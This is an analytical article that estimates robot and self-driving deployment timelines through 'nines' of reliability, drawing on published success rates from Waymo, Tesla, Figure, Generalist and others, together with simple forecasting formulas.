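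Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they could not meet its safety bar at its operating scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Waymo released no test results with the claim, so outsiders can't check how large the shortfall was or whether newer models have closed it. Waymo also has an obvious interest here because, as Axios points out, the standards it recommends would favor the company with the longest record.

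Tesla's case rests on its unsupervised miles and its claim that it can easily add new places. On the Tesla call, Elluswamy said that the cars had driven safely with cameras alone, without the lidar, radar and detailed maps that experts had called necessary. Elluswamy also said that each new city had taken relatively little effort, and expected launch times to keep falling toward zero until Tesla could open whole states at once. Karpathy, who helped build Tesla's system, also thinks its approach is the more scalable one.

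Easy expansion to new cities would weaken one part of the march of nines, the idea that a company loses some of its nines in every new environment. But a quick launch in a city doesn't show that the cars drive reliably there, and Tesla gave no failure rates by city. Its cars would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that they do no worse than the human drivers in Waymo's comparison, and about 4.5 million to show that they do no worse than Waymo. At the growth Musk described, they would reach the first total about two months after the call and the second about six months after it.

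Even a good result would not prove that the whole march can be skipped. Tesla has worked on self-driving for about a decade, and its latest system builds on data from millions of supervised trips. Waymo replaced its early collection of small models with larger ones as AI improved, so its later nines came partly from methods that didn't exist when it started. A better test would be whether a newcomer with neither company's history could reach six nines per mile on injuries within a few years.

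## What the argument implies for robot timelines

To turn the march of nines into a forecast, multiply the nines a robot still lacks by the time each one takes:

years left = (nines needed − nines now) × years per nine

If each nine takes two years, a robot that has one nine and needs three will take four years to get there. The robot's current reliability, the reliability the job needs and the time per nine are all uncertain, and estimates of the time per nine range from about three months to ten years. The nines also have to be measured over the same unit throughout, such as an attempt or a shift.

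### Where robots are now

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the public evidence task by task for the research organization Epoch AI in February.

| Task | Success rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | over 99%, possibly 99.9% | 2 to 3 |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 2.2 |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | 2 |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | 95% | 1.3 |
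| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | 1.3 |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | 0.8 |
| Folding jeans and other harder clothes | 75% | 0.6 |
| Physical Intelligence's "Olympic" tasks, such as turning a key | 52% | 0.3 |

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and the warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists. The figures also measure different things. The napkin robot, made by DYNA Robotics, folded more than 850 napkins without anyone stepping in, so its five or so failures were presumably bad folds that didn't stop the work. Some tasks, such as making pasta and assembling flat-pack furniture, had no success rate because no general-purpose robot had done them from start to finish.

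Later results have raised the top of the range. In April, GEN-1 averaged 99 percent on selected tasks, and in June, AGIBOT reported 99.99 percent for loading tablets. Both companies tested their robots at fixed stations.

The best evidence on unfamiliar homes comes from Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots. In September it rented 30 homes around San Francisco, where it tested robots running its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, which is a little over a third of a nine. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and a single safety intervention counted as failure. If tidying alone had a 56 percent success rate, the product rule would imply a success rate of about 96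 percent per toy, or 1.4 nines.

Success rates are lower on harder sets of tasks. On 1 December, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported a new leader on RoboDojo-Sim, a simulated benchmark, with an average success rate of 36 percent. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in a related benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which robots succeeded at about 12 percent of household tasks.

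Rankings also call for some caution. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from roboticist Chris Paxton's newsletter It Can Think, describes teams that volunteered to compare control models for a shared ranking but often didn't finish their assigned comparisons. But gaming can't plausibly explain a spread from four nines for tablets to a twentieth of a nine for the hardest tasks, so the formula has to be applied to one job at a time.

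### How many nines a job needs

Suppose each success is worth V to the owner, in money or minutes, and each failure costs C. With a failure rate f, the robot breaks even when (1 − f)V = fC, which gives f = V/(V + C), or

nines needed = log₁₀(1 + C/V)

When failures are expensive, a tenfold increase in their cost adds one nine to the reliability a buyer needs. The formula leaves out the price of the robot, so the buyer needs somewhat higher reliability than it gives.

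Folding laundry at home doesn't require much reliability. If a good fold saves 20 seconds and a bad one takes 40 seconds to find and redo, the robot breaks even at a 67 percent success rate, or about half a nine. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability would open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. Ninety percent is one nine, but how demanding that is depends on whether success is measured per towel or per load. At 90 percent per towel, a load of 30 leaves three to refold on average. For 90 percent of loads to contain no bad folds, the robot needs 99.65 percent per towel, or about 2.5 nines.

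A factory line needs higher reliability because a stopped robot holds up other work. In *Capability vs. Deployability*, written with Paxton, Tinelli sets the bar at 99.5 percent uptime, which allows one minute of stoppage for every 199 minutes of running. The success rate this requires of a robot with a 30-second cycle depends on how long each stoppage lasts.

| Time to restart after a failure | Failures allowed | Nines needed |
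|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 in 130 attempts | 2.1 |
| 2 minutes | 1 in 800 attempts | 2.9 |
| 1 hour | 1 in 24,000 attempts | 4.4 |

Having someone nearby who can restart the robot in 20 seconds, rather than waiting an hour for a technician, is therefore worth more than two nines. This is the practical value of what Tinelli and Paxton call failing gracefully.

People nearby can also raise the requirement. A child next to a robot carrying a kettle can't correct the robot's mistake and may be hurt by it. Suppose a household robot carries ten hot drinks a day, and one spill in 100 scalds someone. At four nines per drink, each home has a spill about every three years and a scald about every 270 years, a rate the owner might accept. But a million such homes would have ten scalds a day. Reducing that to about 37 a year would take six nines.

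A robot needs more nines for some actions than for others. A panel described in Stanford Robotics Center's *From Foundation Models to Working Robots* pointed out that safety depends on the object, the place, who is nearby and the consequences of a failure. An owner can let a robot fold towels but forbid it to touch the kettle, whereas a robotaxi can't avoid every difficult junction on the way to the airport.

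### Is one nine enough to be useful?

Some robots are already useful at two nines. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent of the towels passed the quality check. Amazon's Vulcan, which picks and stows goods in warehouses, calls a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item.

There is less evidence for one nine. The closest case in Epoch AI's review is Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. The company said a person had to control the robots remotely in many unusual situations, and it published little performance data. A home robot with one nine could still sell, since nobody has to stand beside it while it folds laundry, but this is a forecast.

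Low speed also reduces a robot's value. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. They argue that speed is not the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but at those speeds 20 hours of robot work replaces only two to seven hours of human work. That is too little to replace an eight-hour factory shift, though a family that is out all day won't mind the slowness. Tinelli and Paxton consider slowness a barrier for industrial customers.

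A robot that is useful at a 99 percent success rate also earns money while its developers find the remaining failures, whereas developers of driverless cars had to pay a test driver to sit in every car at that stage.

### How long each nine takes

The most encouraging evidence is that GEN-1 gained about 1.6 nines over GEN-0 in five months, or a little over three months per nine. Driving took 20 to 30 months per nine by Karpathy's rough recollection of Tesla, or about 5.5 years per nine by the trend METR found in Tesla's disengagements.

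Part of the jump may be a saving in data more than a gain in reliability. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the older model had already reached 99 percent in certain cases when the company trained it on plenty of examples of the task. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that each of the new results took only about an hour of robot data. A factory willing to collect many more hours might have had two nines on some jobs in 2025. The new model reached two nines with much less task data, which matters commercially but doesn't show that a third nine will arrive three months later.

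The jump also started from 64 percent, where common causes of failure are still easy to find, whereas Karpathy's pace for Tesla presumably describes progress through later nines.

Playground, which combines many robot benchmarks into one index, gives two other estimates. If the pace since September continues for a year, the leading system will finish nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, up from one in ten. At the slower pace of the past two years, it will finish about a quarter of them.

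Nines are a poor measure of progress at low success rates. Improving from 10 to 50 percent adds only a quarter of a nine, though it makes the odds of success nine times better. At high success rates, a tenfold improvement in the odds adds almost exactly one nine. In Playground's fast projection, the success rate rises from 10 to 90 percent in a year, an 81-fold improvement in the odds. In the slow one, the odds improve threefold in a year. If the odds kept improving at those rates beyond 90 percent, each nine would take about six months in the fast projection and about 25 months in the slow one. The slower figure falls in the middle of Karpathy's range for Tesla.

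The fast projection relies on three months of data. Two language models released within eight days of each other, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, account for most of the recent jump. Models built for robots are still on the slower trend. But the improvement was broad. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in those three months, after rising only eight points in the previous year.

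### From a fixed task to a new home

Making a robot more reliable at a fixed task may barely improve its reliability in an unfamiliar place. Suppose a robot fails on 1 percent of attempts in familiar situations and 50 percent in unfamiliar ones, and a fifth of the situations in a new home are unfamiliar. Its failure rate there is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50, or 10.8 percent. If engineers add a full nine in familiar situations, cutting that failure rate to 0.1 percent, the overall rate in the new home drops only to 10.1 percent, a gain of 0.03 nines.

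So the three-month pace can't be applied to homes without evidence that the gains carry over. Rivière and Denain consider achieving this transfer the main obstacle between demonstrations and products, and advise assuming that gains don't carry over unless a company has shown that they do. Customers still do much of the work of adapting models to their own uses. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which companies that deploy robots upload data from their own application and fine-tune a model on it.

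Figure directly measured how well its robots worked in unseen places, an ability its chief executive called "the holy grail for robotics" (Adcock, 2026). The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere. The company collected no data in the 30 homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding were new to the model.

Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, presents the result as a rise from 9 to 56 percent one month into a huge data-collection program, and asks whether 95 percent could follow within months. But the 9 percent is the success rate of a control model that Figure trained without the new data, so the rise doesn't measure the pace of progress. The previous model, Helix 02, had about the same success rate as the new one, but only at the site where Figure had collected its training data. Figure's progress between the two models was therefore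 almost entirely in the number of places where the robot works, and the forecast formula would count that as no progress.

Reaching a 95 percent success rate would mean cutting failures from 44 to 5 percent, nearly the tenfold cut that counts as one nine. Koetsier mentions that Figure can forecast gains from data to four decimal places, but 腾讯科技 clarifies that the forecast is for the model's error in predicting the next movement, not its success rate.

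More tests now separate practice from performance in new places. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models practice each of ten tasks five times with a simulated humanoid, then attempt it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This design measures transfer well, but ten scenes are too few to show a 90 percent success rate on any task, because even after a perfect score the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent.

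### Putting the numbers in

The table applies the formula to three jobs at roughly the pace of GEN-1, Karpathy's pace for Tesla and METR's trend for Tesla. The starting level for hot drinks is a guess.

| Job | Nines now | Nines needed | At 3.2 months per nine | At 2 years per nine | At 5.5 years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chores in unfamiliar homes | 0.4 | 1 | 2 months | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
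| Factory job with two-minute stoppages | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5 months | 3 years | 9 years |
| Carrying hot drinks in a million homes | 1 | 6 | 16 months | 10 years | 28 years |

The assumed pace of progress changes every time estimate by a factor of about twenty. The number of nines needed matters almost as much, since at any given pace, reaching the reliability needed for the hot drinks takes about eight times as long as for the chores. Uncertainty about today's reliability matters least for the hot drinks, where half a nine either way is a tenth of the improvement still needed.

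The fast column is most believable for a company that chooses a suitable job, builds a station around it and needs no more than two nines. For homes, the middle column is a better guess, because Figure's latest model mostly gained the ability to work in new places, and Playground's two-year trend implies a similar pace. At that pace, robots would be useful for laundry and tidying within a few years but would not handle kettles until well into the 2030s. If the faster pace since September continued, robots would do the laundry and tidying sooner, but collecting evidence of six nines would still take a long time.

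The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, expects much slower progress. In his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) allows at least ten years of steady improvement between a laboratory demonstration and a cheap product that works 99.9 percent of the time, and another ten years for each further nine. By this rule, the factory job would be ready about a decade after its first demonstration, and the hot drinks after about forty years.

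Brooks presents the rule as a lesson from his long career and gives no data for it in the talk. AGIBOT's tablet loading seems to contradict the rule, under which four nines should take twenty years. But factory robots have done close to the same thing for decades, moving identical objects between fixed positions, so the twenty years arguably began long ago. GEN-1's 1,800 blocks in a row are harder to reconcile with the rule, because a general model reached nearly three nines on that task after about an hour of robot data. However, an unbroken run doesn't show low cost or well-understood limits, which Brooks's standard also requires. In 2025, Brooks still listed dexterous handling at even a tenth of human ability as a developing capability.

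Forecasters can be too pessimistic as well. The engineer who devised the tasks in the "Olympic" challenge thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots performed such tasks within months. Their average success rate was 52 percent, so the surprise was how soon the first successes came. Brooks's rule concerns the progress after that point.

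### Capable is not the same as deployable

Tinelli and Paxton would object that the formula leaves out some of what deployment requires. They call a robot capable when it reliably does its task in a fairly controlled setting. They call it deployable when it also fails gracefully, can be maintained by people who didn't build it, and pays for itself. They estimate that a laundry robot working six days a week would pay for itself in 10 to 12 months.

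Some of the work of deploying a robot is separate from making it more reliable. A factory may have to rewire a hall or move its machines before a robot can use the space, and a smarter model doesn't speed that up. The timeline formula should therefore have another term for the time it takes to install and support the robot at each site. This might be months for a single factory, but it could become the larger part of the wait for a company that wants robots in thousands of different buildings.

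Other parts of deployability depend on the model. Tinelli and Paxton argue that robot foundation models have been trained on data that covers only scattered situations, which makes it hard to estimate their confidence correctly, so they carry mistaken actions through. A robot that doesn't detect its own mistakes needs more nines of reliability for the same job. Remote control can compensate, but it requires a constant fast connection and a paid operator.

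An update can also raise a robot's success rate while making it less fit to deploy. The Stanford Robotics Center panel, which included Chelsea Finn of Physical Intelligence and three people from companies that build robots, warned that a better model can still make the product worse if it slows the line or behaves in ways the customer's staff don't expect.

The strongest reply is that these costs should fall as general models spread. If one model can serve many jobs, a company can develop the monitoring, training and support once and reuse them, as Physical Intelligence is trying to do with its service. Tinelli and Paxton accept that the potential reward is enormous, but they still expect most near-term value to come from dull machines that move material.

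### One nine by the end of 2026?

Early in 2026, Rintamaki forecast in *The One Nine Thesis* that robotic manipulation could reach human speed and at least 90 percent general-purpose reliability in the real world by the end of the year. Rintamaki called the claim "very provocative" and acknowledged that the tests available to measure it were primitive.

The reasoning was that robotics had many inputs to scale at once, including simulation, internet video, first-person video, remote operation and computing time while the robot works. The robot maker 1X had just given its robots new abilities using only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of remote operation. Rintamaki thought such inputs could grow more than a hundredfold within the year.

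With less than a month left, the forecast looks wrong on reliability. Figure's 56 percent success rate is the best result from a large test in unfamiliar homes, and that test covered only three chores. Reaching 90 percent would mean eliminating more than three quarters of the failures. Success rates are even lower on benchmarks with harder tasks.

Speed is no closer to Rintamaki's forecast. In *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), 智东西 timed Figure's robot at more than five minutes for four towels. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds with 99 percent success, so Rintamaki's numbers may hold for selected jobs, but the forecast was for general-purpose work.

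The prediction about data was much more accurate. Figure's collection program gathers about 35 minutes of human experience every second, according to 腾讯科技. At that rate, it collects 90,000 hours, a hundred times 1X's 900, in less than two days. Data grew as Rintamaki expected, but reliability didn't keep pace, which is what the low exponents in robot scaling studies would suggest. If Playground's fast projection is right, robots will reach one nine on its hardest tasks about a year late, and will take about three minutes per task.

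### Does pretraining supply the early nines?

The comparison with driving may make robot timelines look too long. Patel raised this objection when he and Karpathy discussed why self-driving took so long. He argued that much of the time went into building reliable perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unusual scenes, such as a person waving traffic down a different road. Models pretrained on text and images now provide both "for free", so bringing AI to a new field should be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

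Karpathy agreed only in part. Pretrained models are more general than a driving system, and Karpathy granted that a special-purpose system may in some ways be harder to build because it isn't derived from something broader. But nobody knows how much the models provide without further work. They still make mistakes and have many gaps, and Karpathy didn't think that "magical generalization" comes automatically. The two were mainly discussing software agents, but Karpathy added that working with bits is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, which suggests even more caution about robots.

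Robot experiments since then support Patel's view of the start of the march. Pretraining raised Figure's success rate in new homes from 9 to 56 percent with everything else unchanged. It raised Generalist's average success rate from 19 percent to the 64 percent achieved by GEN-0. Each gain is about a third of a nine, but each improves the odds of success roughly tenfold, enough to add a whole nine at higher success rates. Skills can also transfer between machines. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller arms.

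A faster pace would shorten the forecast more than a better start. Starting with the first nine already achieved would save two years at Karpathy's pace, but the estimate already assumes that start, so the hot drinks would still be ten years away. If perception and common sense had instead accounted for half the work on every nine in driving, robots could progress twice as fast, and the wait would fall to five years. None of the robot experiments can settle which case is closer to the truth, because pretraining has mostly been tested where robots without it fail at least half the time.

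Anthropic has tested something closer to Patel's idea of common sense by having general AI models supervise a specialized control model for a robot arm. Newer supervisors were better at recognizing when a proposed movement would fail. The strongest supervisors helped on tasks the control model couldn't do alone, but on other tasks the combination did slightly worse than the control model by itself. So far, general knowledge has expanded the range of tasks robots can attempt more than it has improved their reliability on tasks they already do well.
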